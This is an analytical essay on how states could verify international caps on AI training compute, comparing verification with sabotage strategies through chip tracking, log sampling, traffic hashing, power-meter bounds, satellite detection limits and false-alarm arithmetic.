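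The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let inspectors wait at the gates of former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left. But AI chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles, and inspectors can't easily tell what a chip does by looking at it. China is also building its own supply chain, so verifiers would need access to Chinese factories as well as to the companies above. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips is technically feasible, but they don't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

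If no new chip can disappear on its way to a data center, a rival can build a secret cluster only from chips that already existed when the treaty began. The search for hidden chips then becomes a task for the start of the treaty rather than a permanent one.

### What the chips could have done

With the list in hand, the verifier can use the formula for a training run (chips × peak rate × utilization × time) to calculate how much work the declared chips were capable of. For the data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, over 90 days:

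10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP per run and the operator declares 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of work for the period. Most of it went to serving customers, and the rest to a few training runs, each below the cap. About 6 × 10^25 FLOP beyond the declared work remain unexplained, which is enough for a run six times the cap.

The verifier cannot yet conclude that anyone has cheated, because the declared work would account for all the computation if the chips ran at 32% utilization rather than 40%. The verifier therefore has to know the actual utilization, and it can't rely only on the operator's word. It would want records of how many chips were idle or broken, and an independent estimate of how efficiently the declared work should have run on that equipment. Baker and colleagues list making such an estimate among the open research problems.

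When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later demand that the operator pause the cluster. An operator might refuse to explain, but states could agree beforehand to treat refusal as a violation.

Whether the gap matters depends on the cap. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the gap would be big enough for 60 illegal runs. Under a cap of 10^27, an operator that left the same gap every 90 days would need about four years to accumulate enough compute for one. To rule out an illegal run at this data center during the 90 days, the verifier must account for all but 3% of its capacity if the cap is 10^25, and all but 0.3% if the cap is 10^24. If the cap is 10^27, the verifier doesn't have to account for any of it, because the whole data center couldn't do that much computation in 90 days. But a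 run can last longer than 90 days or use several data centers, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained work over time and across sites.

Scher and Thiergart call this procedure compute accounting and describe it in chip-hours. The operator logs what its chips did, and the verifier confirms as much of the log as it can. The operator then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. They warn that this argument is hard to make with most ways of checking the log.

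### Re-running a sample of the work

The entries in a log can add up to the correct total even if some are false. An operator that declared 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP could have recorded an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP, only 4% of that total, as serving customers.

Verifiers could test the log by repeating some of the work. To check training, the verifier takes a copy of the model that the developer saved partway through, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. To check use by customers, it gives the declared model some of the recorded requests and compares the answers. Yonadav Shavit proposed checks of this kind in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Koopmanschap and Barten cite the paper for both re-running work and tracking chips from the factory.

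The verifier can choose entries at random instead of repeating everything. If a fraction *p* of the entries are false, the chance that a sample of *k* entries includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This formula comes from a paper on recording network traffic, but it applies equally to re-running. Suppose the entries are all the same size and the false ones cover an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3% of what the data center can do in 90 days. A sample of 100 entries would include at least one false entry about 96% of the time. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need about 1,000 entries to have the same chance. The required sample size depends on the share of false entries rather than the total number of entries, so a verifier can check even a very large log this way.

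This only helps if the verifier can recognize a false entry, which is hard. Chips round their results and may get slightly different answers when they do the same calculation in a different order. To get an exact match, the verifier would have to know which chips and software the operator used and how it grouped the work. An operator could also design its declared work to fool the test. It could claim that its chips repeated the same calculation a thousand times, do the calculation once, and use the saved time for a secret run. Re-running the declared work would reproduce every answer, so the verifier would not notice the secret run. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop tests for deceptive code and data before states rely on re-running.

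The verifier also needs computers on which to run these checks. The operator won't give its models and customer data to a foreign inspector, and the inspector won't trust results from the operator's own machines. Both sides would have to accept a separate cluster that takes in the sensitive data and releases little more than the result of the check. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order".

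### Telling training from serving customers

A verifier could avoid much re-running if it had a simple way to confirm that a data center only served customers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use and other outside measurements would be enough against a determined state. They think these measurements would be more useful if inspectors could look at the operator's code for a while to learn what normal work looks like.

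They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. A chip that answers customers sends out text, which is very little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups would have trouble working together on a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

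These groups work better for some caps than for others. A group of 128 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would take more than six years to do 10^25 FLOP but only about seven and a half months to do 10^24. The draft treaty would therefore need smaller groups or another way to monitor what each group does.

A more serious objection is that researchers keep finding ways to train over slow links. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind in which developers trained models over links about a hundred times slower than such training had needed, with comparable results. They conclude that verifiers should use limits on connections only together with methods that count the total work. States could slow the links further, but only as long as customers' requests could still get through.

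### Recording what goes in and out

A verifier could watch the data center's external network cables instead of its chips. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that would keep evidence of all traffic into and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design for a device to do this.

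Their device calculates a hash of each batch of data that passes through the cable. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can recover the data from it. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks it against the declaration. If the operator has altered the data in the meantime, it will no longer match the hash.

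Both sides must be able to trust the device. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, simple components that send part of the light in a fiber down a second path. The splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and let the verifier confirm that nobody has tampered with the hashes, without either side having to trust the other's processors.

Traffic records make it harder to benefit from a secret training run, though they won't stop one. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a finished model is a very large set of files, which the operator would have to get out past the recorder. It follows from their design that if the operator used the model inside the data center instead, its answers would have to leave by the same cable, and they shouldn't match the declared model's answers when the verifier repeats the work. An operator might still smuggle out some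 information by hiding it in ordinary-looking answers, and inspectors would have to make sure the building had no other connection to the outside.

The design builds on devices that already exist in some form, such as the taps that stock exchanges use to record trades. But as of June 2026, the researchers hadn't tested the complete system. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

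### Looking for undeclared chips

None of these methods can detect a data center that isn't on the list. Governments can look for chips in their own territory by requiring owners to report them, checking sales records, and questioning the technicians who build data centers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could register data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 over the next thirty, and smaller ones later. This would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

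More fundamentally, a government could sabotage its own search. If it wants to keep a secret project, it can question the wrong technicians and overlook relevant sales records. Foreign verifiers would need sources that this government doesn't control, such as satellites, spies, whistleblowers, and inspections of suspicious sites at short notice. Even with these sources, verifiers would find it harder to rule out a violation if a smaller cluster were enough to break the cap.

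### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues would combine the methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that together cover all four ways of cheating, so one complete layer could, in principle, verify the whole agreement even if the others failed.

| Layer | What it does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their own work | Gives the clearest view of what chips do | Owners may have to replace insecure chips, and the manufacturer may not be trustworthy |
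| Network taps | Devices read the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declaration | Inspectors can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, with re-running | Meters estimate the total work, and a trusted cluster repeats some of it | Works with existing chips | Needs trusted clusters and solutions to several research problems |
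| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations and receive protection | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Staff may be good liars |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | A state can act alone | Other states have trouble checking the findings |

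Some of the six layers could fail together. Network taps and sensors would probably both need a trusted cluster to analyze what they collect, so a flaw in that cluster could ruin both. Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same staff, so a government would weaken both by giving a secret project to a small group of loyal people. That would also leave foreign spies fewer people to recruit.

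The layers also differ greatly in how ready they are to use. Verifiers could start using whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence with relatively little preparation. Some of the security features that the first layer needs are already common on AI chips, but a capable state could still tamper with them. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies for the first three layers did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. They expected that states could get around these layers until researchers made much more progress.

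Chips could also enforce a cap themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a system in which each chip is licensed for a set number of operations and stops when it has used them up. Engineers could add a basic version to existing chips within about a year with a firmware update, but a well-equipped owner could probably defeat it. A secure version needs tamper-proof hardware, which is still several years away. In Aguirre's scheme, the hardware would report its compute use directly to an international agency. Under either scheme, a developer could try to split a large run into many small ones, so someone would still have to work out which chips contributed to which model.

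Scher and Thiergart note that better access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data center, count the chips and look at the cables depends less on sophisticated devices. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors can't tell whether the chips in a declared facility are being used within the rules, the owner must switch them off, and the inspectors only have to confirm that they stay off. States could do this with today's tools, but customers would lose the use of the chips, and it wouldn't address chips that inspectors had never found.

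## How complete must the picture be?

Any search will miss some chips, so a saboteur and a verifier both need to know how much they can miss. For the saboteur, that depends on the goal: gaps are tolerable if it only wants to delay the rival's project, but it can miss very little if it wants to stop the project. A verifier can't tolerate gaps under a strict cap, though it can miss quite a lot under the highest of the proposed caps.

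### How small a data center can analysts find?

The most direct public answer is in *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten argue there that as a cap gets lower, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can watch each known chip under any cap, but the smaller a hidden site is, the more it resembles the buildings around it.

They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can detect most facilities above that size, but detection quickly gets worse below it. The last column of the table uses a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for the largest sites was probably too low.

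| Size of site | Power | What an analyst can see from above | Data centers worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

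The limit depends on cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a building this small stands out.

The direct evidence for the limit is thin. It comes from one openly available classifier, Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence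 agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't show.

Recognizing a data center is also easier than finding one in a large country. FAS mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual features. So 10 megawatts is probably closer to the smallest site an analyst could recognize than to the smallest a government could count on finding. Epoch AI says the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

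All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if somebody is, a state can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more research. A September 2026 study, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, finds that underwater data centers are a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement but doesn't put the risk at zero.

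The limit also applies to power rather than compute, and newer chips provide more compute per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Data centers* imply nearly 1,200 at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, so a 10-megawatt site with similar equipment would hold about 12,000. Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the company's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold only 4,800. For the same compute, a secret Chinese cluster would need about two and a half times as much power with Huawei's chips as with the equipment in Colossus 2, which would make it easier to find.

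### How many chips are unaccounted for?

A state can also estimate how many chips manufacturers have sold, then subtract the ones it can locate to see how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data. They report 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owner and placed about 15% in identified facilities.

Epoch's pages show that two of these figures need correcting. The 20.2 million measures compute in H100-equivalents, not the number of physical chips. The difference is large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips called TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

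The 15% estimate mentioned earlier is from November 2025 and is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* then covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By the end of March 2026, Epoch had located 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million, or 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch raised its estimate to 44% in September, and it stood at 45% on November 6.

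Epoch AI, a small research group, tripled its coverage of the world's AI compute in a year, mostly from public sources, while the total was growing. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to find large data centers. But the 90% confidence interval for its latest figure is 30% to 78%, so it may have missed anywhere from about a fifth to more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody outside the industry knows the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals for its sales estimates run from about two thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. If a state knew a rival's stock only that well and estimated it at one million H100-equivalents, the true number could be anywhere from about 670,000 to 1.5 million. The state could locate 900,000 and not know whether the other 100,000 existed.

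Tracing chips to their owners helps a verifier more than a saboteur. A verifier who knows that a company bought 50,000 chips can ask to see them. A saboteur needs to know where the chips are and who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track location, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer that uses them.

About 4.5 million H100-equivalents are outside the 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown buyers. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they offer this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is too high to reassure a verifier, because a million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the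 proposed caps allows.

Epoch AI's estimate of China's compute excludes smuggled chips, but Epoch has also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that money would buy roughly 100,000 of them, or about 9% of the 1.12 million. This is a crude estimate, since the trade figures cover whole servers and may have other explanations. An analyst with only public data could easily miss a tenth of a rival's compute.

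### What happens if a tenth is missing?

Suppose that a rival has one million H100-equivalents and that the watching state has missed 10% of them. If it attacks, it disables every site it knows about. The time the project needs is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − share disabled)

With 90% of the chips disabled, this comes to 1 / 0.1, so the project takes ten times as long.

Now suppose the same state is verifying a compute cap instead. The 100,000 H100-equivalents it missed can do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, by the same calculation a verifier uses for declared chips. That would exceed a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^27.

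The table repeats both calculations for other gaps.

| Share missed | H100-equivalents missed | Time needed after a strike | Hidden work possible in 90 days | Caps this would break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 2 times as long | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 |
| 30% | 300,000 | 3.3 times | 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 times | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 and 10^25 |
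| 1% | 10,000 | 100 times | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 |

The strike column assumes that the project was using all of the rival's chips and can continue on the surviving chips from a saved copy. It also assumes that the surviving chips work together as efficiently as before, that the disabled sites stay disabled, and that the rival gets no new chips. The columns on hidden work assume that all the missed chips work on one run at 40% utilization, with no help from declared chips. They use the 16-bit speed of an H100. Using the 8-bit speed, as Epoch does to rate the chip, would roughly double the amounts of hidden work.

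On these assumptions, a verifier who wants to rule out a hidden run that exceeds the cap within 90 days can miss about 320 of the rival's million H100-equivalents (0.03%) if the cap is 10^24, 3,200 (0.3%) if it is 10^25, and 320,000 (32%) if it is 10^27.

The first two amounts are well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites stop being reliable, so even complete satellite coverage of the country could not confirm compliance with a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. A verifier would have to rely on chip registers, informants and inspections. Under a cap of 10^27, a single hidden cluster would need 320,000 H100-equivalents to break the limit in 90 days, more than three times the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's doubtful range. Satellites would be useful there, as long as the rival kept its hidden chips together.

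The saboteur is better off than the verifier under the two lower caps. It can miss 10% of the chips and still slow the rival tenfold, whereas the same gap makes a verifier's assurance worthless. Under the highest cap, the verifier is better off. Even if it has missed 30% of the chips, it can correctly say that the missing chips were not enough for an illegal run in the past 90 days, while a saboteur with the same gap can only make the project take about three times as long.

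Each extra site also becomes more valuable to the saboteur as the list nears completion, so an intelligence agency that has found nearly everything still has good reason to keep looking. Disabling 80% of the chips makes the project take five times as long, disabling 90% makes it take ten times as long, and disabling 95% makes it take twenty times as long.

### Delaying a project or stopping it

A tenfold slowdown may not be decisive, because the length of the delay depends on the length of the original job. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the full million H100-equivalents 29 days. The surviving 100,000 would need 290 days, so the attack would delay the run by less than nine months. The rival would finish it on the surviving chips before it could build a new data center, which usually takes 18 to 30 months.

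If the project needed 90 days on the whole million, the survivors would take 900 days, long enough for new construction to matter. Suppose the rival took 18 months to replace everything it had lost. By then the survivors would have done about 60% of the work, and the restored million could do the rest in five weeks. The project would take about 19 months rather than the 30 that the formula gives.

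The formula is even more misleading if the feared project uses only some of the rival's chips. Suppose it uses 200,000 of the million, and the rest serve customers or other research. If an attack left 100,000 chips anywhere in the country, the government could order their owners to give them all to the project. The project would then take twice as long, not ten times as long. If it had been using only 100,000, it might lose little more than the time needed to move the work.

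So a saboteur has to know how much compute the project uses and what other work the rival would interrupt to keep it running. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. An attack there would affect all three, but if another site were lost, the owner could also give one of them the chips the other two were using.

Better algorithms make a cap less effective over time, and they would also help a project recover from an attack. If an attack left only a tenth of the chips, but the developers learned to do the job with a tenth of the computation, they could still finish on the original schedule.

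The value of a delay also depends on what happens to the attacker. If the attacker's AI projects continue at full speed, a rival working at a tenth of its former pace has probably lost the race. But MAIM is supposed to be mutual. If the rival retaliates and disables 90% of the attacker's chips too, both sides slow down by the same factor and whichever was ahead stays ahead.

A state that wants to stop the project needs a much fuller picture. No project stops completely while it has chips left, so "stop" has to mean a delay long enough that the result no longer matters. To delay a run of 10^27 FLOP by five years, for example, the attacker must find and disable more than 98% of the rival's million H100-equivalents, leaving fewer than about 16,000 working. If the dangerous model needed only 10^26 FLOP, the attacker could leave no more than about 1,600.

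Satellites can find a surviving cluster of 16,000 chips if nobody has hidden it, but Koopmanschap and Barten say a state can't rule out a cluster of that size under deliberate concealment. A cluster of 1,600 is too small for satellites to find even if nobody hides it. The saboteur must therefore show, as a verifier must, that no cluster big enough to do the job exists outside its list. A verifier who had to rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP over five years would arrive at the same threshold of 16,000 chips. Whether strike-readiness tolerates gaps depends on how much delay is needed, so advocates of deterrence should say how much they think is enough.

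### If training is spread over many sites

So far the calculations have treated compute as one pool. But the attacker's chances also depend on how many sites the project uses.

Suppose the attacker again has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten data centers, as in the earlier example, but the project is now spread evenly across them. The last column includes cases in which the project stops altogether.

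| Sites the project uses | Chance that the attack disables all of them | Chance that the project takes at least five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.9% |

Spreading the project across many sites makes it almost impossible to stop but does not, by itself, protect it from a long delay. A rival with one site has a 10% chance of losing nothing, while a rival with a hundred will almost certainly lose most of its capacity but keep some. A developer that mainly feared total loss would therefore want to spread out its chips, and an attacker that only wanted a delay could accept this because the outcome would be more predictable.

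But the attacker is unlikely to keep its 90% chance as the sites get smaller. A million H100-equivalents divided among 100 sites is 10,000 each, which is Koopmanschap and Barten's limit for satellites. Divided among 1,000 sites, it is 1,000 each, well below that limit. If the attacker then found only half of the sites, the project would take twice as long. Spreading compute across small enough sites therefore damages both aims, but it takes much less spreading to damage the hope of stopping a project.

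Under a cap, several small hidden sites can add up to a violation. Ten sites of 320 H100-equivalents each could together reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and none would be anywhere near visible to satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training over slow connections could eventually use consumer graphics chips, which their analysis leaves out. Epoch AI's totals also exclude them, because they cover only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers. If consumer chips became useful for large runs, both a saboteur and a verifier would have to start their searches from a much larger total number of chips.

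The verifier has one advantage over the saboteur, who has to find most of the sites. If the treaty requires states to declare their clusters, a verifier needs to find only one undeclared site to show that the rival has cheated. A cheater would need 32 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each to break a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that all 32 would stay hidden is about 3%. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the cheater would need only one site of 3,200 H100-equivalents and would have a 90% chance of keeping it secret.

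These odds assume that each discovery is independent, which favors one side or the other. One informant in the right ministry could reveal all 32 sites, while a blind spot in the search method could hide them all. A verifier who finds one secret site has caught the rival cheating and may have enough evidence to call a treaty meeting, but can't plan an attack without knowing how many more sites there are.

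## What kinds of error can each purpose survive?

A state that has found a rival's data centers can still misjudge how many chips they hold, where the chips are, what the chips are doing, or what the rival wants them for. A saboteur can usually tolerate a wrong chip count, but if it misjudges what a building is for, it could start a war over a harmless one. A verifier can correct that mistake by sending an inspector, but a wrong count can hide the violation it is looking for.

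The table sorts errors by the damage they do to each purpose. The sorting is an inference from how sabotage and inspection work.

| What the state gets wrong | If it relies on sabotage | If it verifies a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Count (how many chips, or how much work they did) | Usually harmless, since the target is the same | Grave if the error is bigger than the rival's margin below the cap |
| Location (where the chips are) | Grave for a missile attack, minor for a cyberattack | Usually harmless, since inspectors can try another building |
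| Function (what the chips are doing) | Grave: it attacks a harmless site or leaves a dangerous one alone | An unnecessary inspection, or a missed violation |
| Intent (what the rival wants them for) | Grave: it may attack a project that was never a bid for dominance | Mostly irrelevant, since the limit applies whatever the purpose |

### A count that is 20% off

Suppose analysts estimate that a site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents when it holds 120,000. The error makes almost no difference to a military planner, because the same attack would disable the site. It matters only for predicting how long the rival would need to recover, and that prediction already has much larger uncertainties.

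The 20,000 uncounted chips matter more to a verifier. At 40% utilization, they could do about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is about six times a cap of 10^25 but only 6% of a cap of 10^27.

A cap on the stock of chips has a different problem, which is that an uncertain count may not show whether a rival has complied. Suppose the limit is one million H100-equivalents and analysts count 900,000, but the true number may be 20% higher or lower. The rival could then have as many as 1.08 million, which is over the limit. The count would have to be below about 833,000 to confirm compliance. An honest rival would therefore have to leave a sixth of its allowance unused to prove that it had complied, and it is hard to see why a government would sign a treaty on those terms.

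### What a power meter can't rule out

Even a perfect count of chips doesn't show how much work they did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much an electricity meter could reveal about that. (Mauricio Baker also worked on the six layers of checking.) A meter is attractive because it sits outside the chips, where the operator can't control its readings, and because inspectors could add one to an existing data center.

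Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy limits the total work:

energy used = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The overhead is the power the machine draws without doing any calculations. If the overhead and the energy per operation were both fixed, the verifier could work out the number of operations from the meter reading. But on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, the researchers measured from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Most of that range came from the number format, meaning how precise the numbers are. Within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation still varied by a factor of two. The same electricity use is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation.

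Kimpson and colleagues express the result as the largest amount of undeclared work that the meter reading can't exclude, as a share of what the chip could have done at its peak. In the worst case this is 1.16, even after the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. So a meter leaves room for more hidden work than the chip's entire rated capacity. (The share can exceed 1 because the researchers measure capacity in the declared format, and the chip is faster in some others.)

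That bound is deliberately pessimistic. It takes the least favorable value of every quantity at once, and perhaps no real workload could combine them all. But the researchers also ran pairs of workloads that used the same amount of energy, and in one pair the undeclared work came to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit for this chip is somewhere between these two figures, neither of which would reassure an inspector.

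The verifier can do better by adding other information. Each row of the table includes the information from the rows above it. The last column applies the share to a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents over 90 days.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of peak capacity | Hidden work at the site |
|---|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
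| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hidden work would cost at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The chips were in use throughout, so their overhead never fell to that of a cold machine | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

These are shares of peak capacity, so the 40% utilization used elsewhere does not apply. For the bottom row:

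10^5 × 10^15 × (7.776 × 10^6) × 0.059 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Even with every extra check and assumption, the meter could not rule out a run nearly five times a cap of 10^25, or 46 times the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. To rule out such runs at this site, the verifier would have to cut the share to about 1.3% for the 10^25 cap and 0.13% for the 10^24 cap. Under a cap of 10^27, even the worst case is just good enough for 90 days, but not for more than about 100.

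The last column is only a rough extrapolation, and Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility. They tested individual A100s and read the energy from a counter on the chip. An outside meter would also register cooling and power-supply losses, which they expect to widen the uncertainty. A large site has thousands of chips behind shared power and cooling equipment, and how to extend the bound to such a site is an open question.

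The lower rows also depend on information a verifier may not have. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original chips, because the energy per operation changes with it. No method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. Without one, re-running leaves the share at about 1, hardly better than the meter alone. The third row assumes something about the hidden work, which the verifier can't see. The researchers say their two test workloads do not set a minimum for useful computation in general.

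Measuring the overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument looks more achievable. Most of the uncertainty in the bottom row comes from the overhead, so this would reduce the share to about 0.03, which is still 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the example site. A power meter is useful as one source of evidence among several, as the paper recommends.

A saboteur could ignore nearly all of this. It might use power draw to tell whether a site is running, and for that it hardly needs to know whether the chips did one unit of work or two.

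### The right ship and the wrong cargo

A wrong address would ruin a missile attack. It could kill uninvolved people, and it would warn the rival, who could then move the work. A wrong address matters less for a cyberattack, because a hacker needs the right network. An inspector who goes to the wrong building wastes a day. Records may also list chips at the wrong site because someone diverted them or a clerk made a mistake. The verifier can't tell which from the records, but can go and look for the serial numbers.

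Mistakes about function are more dangerous because a state can make them even while observing the target. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources, describes one such mistake. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynet's summary of the CNN story, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

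The military identified the right ship but was wrong about its cargo. The analyst had also used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt it more than any other report. If China had agreed beforehand to let inspectors see suspicious cargo, the same error would have led to a request for an inspection and an awkward visit.

### Why most alarms would be false

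Data centers add a difficulty that a single ship doesn't have. There are many buildings to check, and very few of them hide anything.

Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings that could house a cluster of AI chips, and 20 of them contain a hidden one. A detection method, perhaps one combining imagery and power data, flags 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings.

It flags 19 of the 20 hidden sites. It also flags 1% of the other 19,980 buildings, or about 200. The chance that a flagged building really hides a cluster is

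19 / (19 + 200) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven alarms are false, because innocent buildings outnumber hidden clusters by a thousand to one. A 9% chance that a flagged building hides a cluster is plenty for an inspector, who would otherwise have to choose among 20,000 buildings at odds of one in a thousand. It is a terrible basis for a missile attack, because a government that attacked every flagged building would hit about 200 hospitals, warehouses, cryptocurrency mines and other innocent buildings to disable 19 clusters.

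A second method would help a lot if it made different mistakes. If it were just as accurate and entirely independent, and analysts applied it to the flagged buildings, about 18 hidden sites and 2 innocent ones would remain, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two methods will often make the same mistake about a building. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power and needs a lot of cooling, so checks of either could flag it. If the second method wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, about 100 innocent buildings would stay on the list and only 15% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A state preparing an attack therefore needs sources that fail for unrelated reasons, such as a satellite image and an informant.

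Suppose analysts made the method stricter, so that it wrongly flagged only one innocent building in 10,000 but caught just 60% of the hidden sites. They would then have 12 true alarms and 2 false ones. A saboteur would probably prefer this setting, while an inspector would prefer the original, which misses one site instead of eight. The two purposes may therefore need different lists, even if they start from the same raw data.

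The missed site is a problem for the verifier even under the looser setting. Each building the method didn't flag has only about a 0.005% chance of hiding a cluster, far too low to justify a visit. But one of those buildings does hide a cluster, and if that cluster is big enough, the rival has broken the cap.

### How much certainty an attack needs

Whether 9% is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the target is a dangerous project, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous project alone, and *W* the harm from attacking a harmless one. If the only choices are to attack or do nothing, and the attack is sure to work, a government that minimizes its expected losses attacks when

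*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

The same rule applies to inspections, with *W* as the harm from a wasted visit. If missing a hidden cluster is a hundred times worse than a wasted visit, any chance above about 1% that a site hides one justifies an inspection.

If attacking a harmless site and sparing a real target are equally bad, a government must be more than 50% sure that a site is a real target before attacking it. If attacking a harmless site is ten times worse, because it may lead to war between nuclear powers, the government must be more than 91% sure. So far, this agrees with the common-sense view that a government should not bomb a building on a 9% suspicion.

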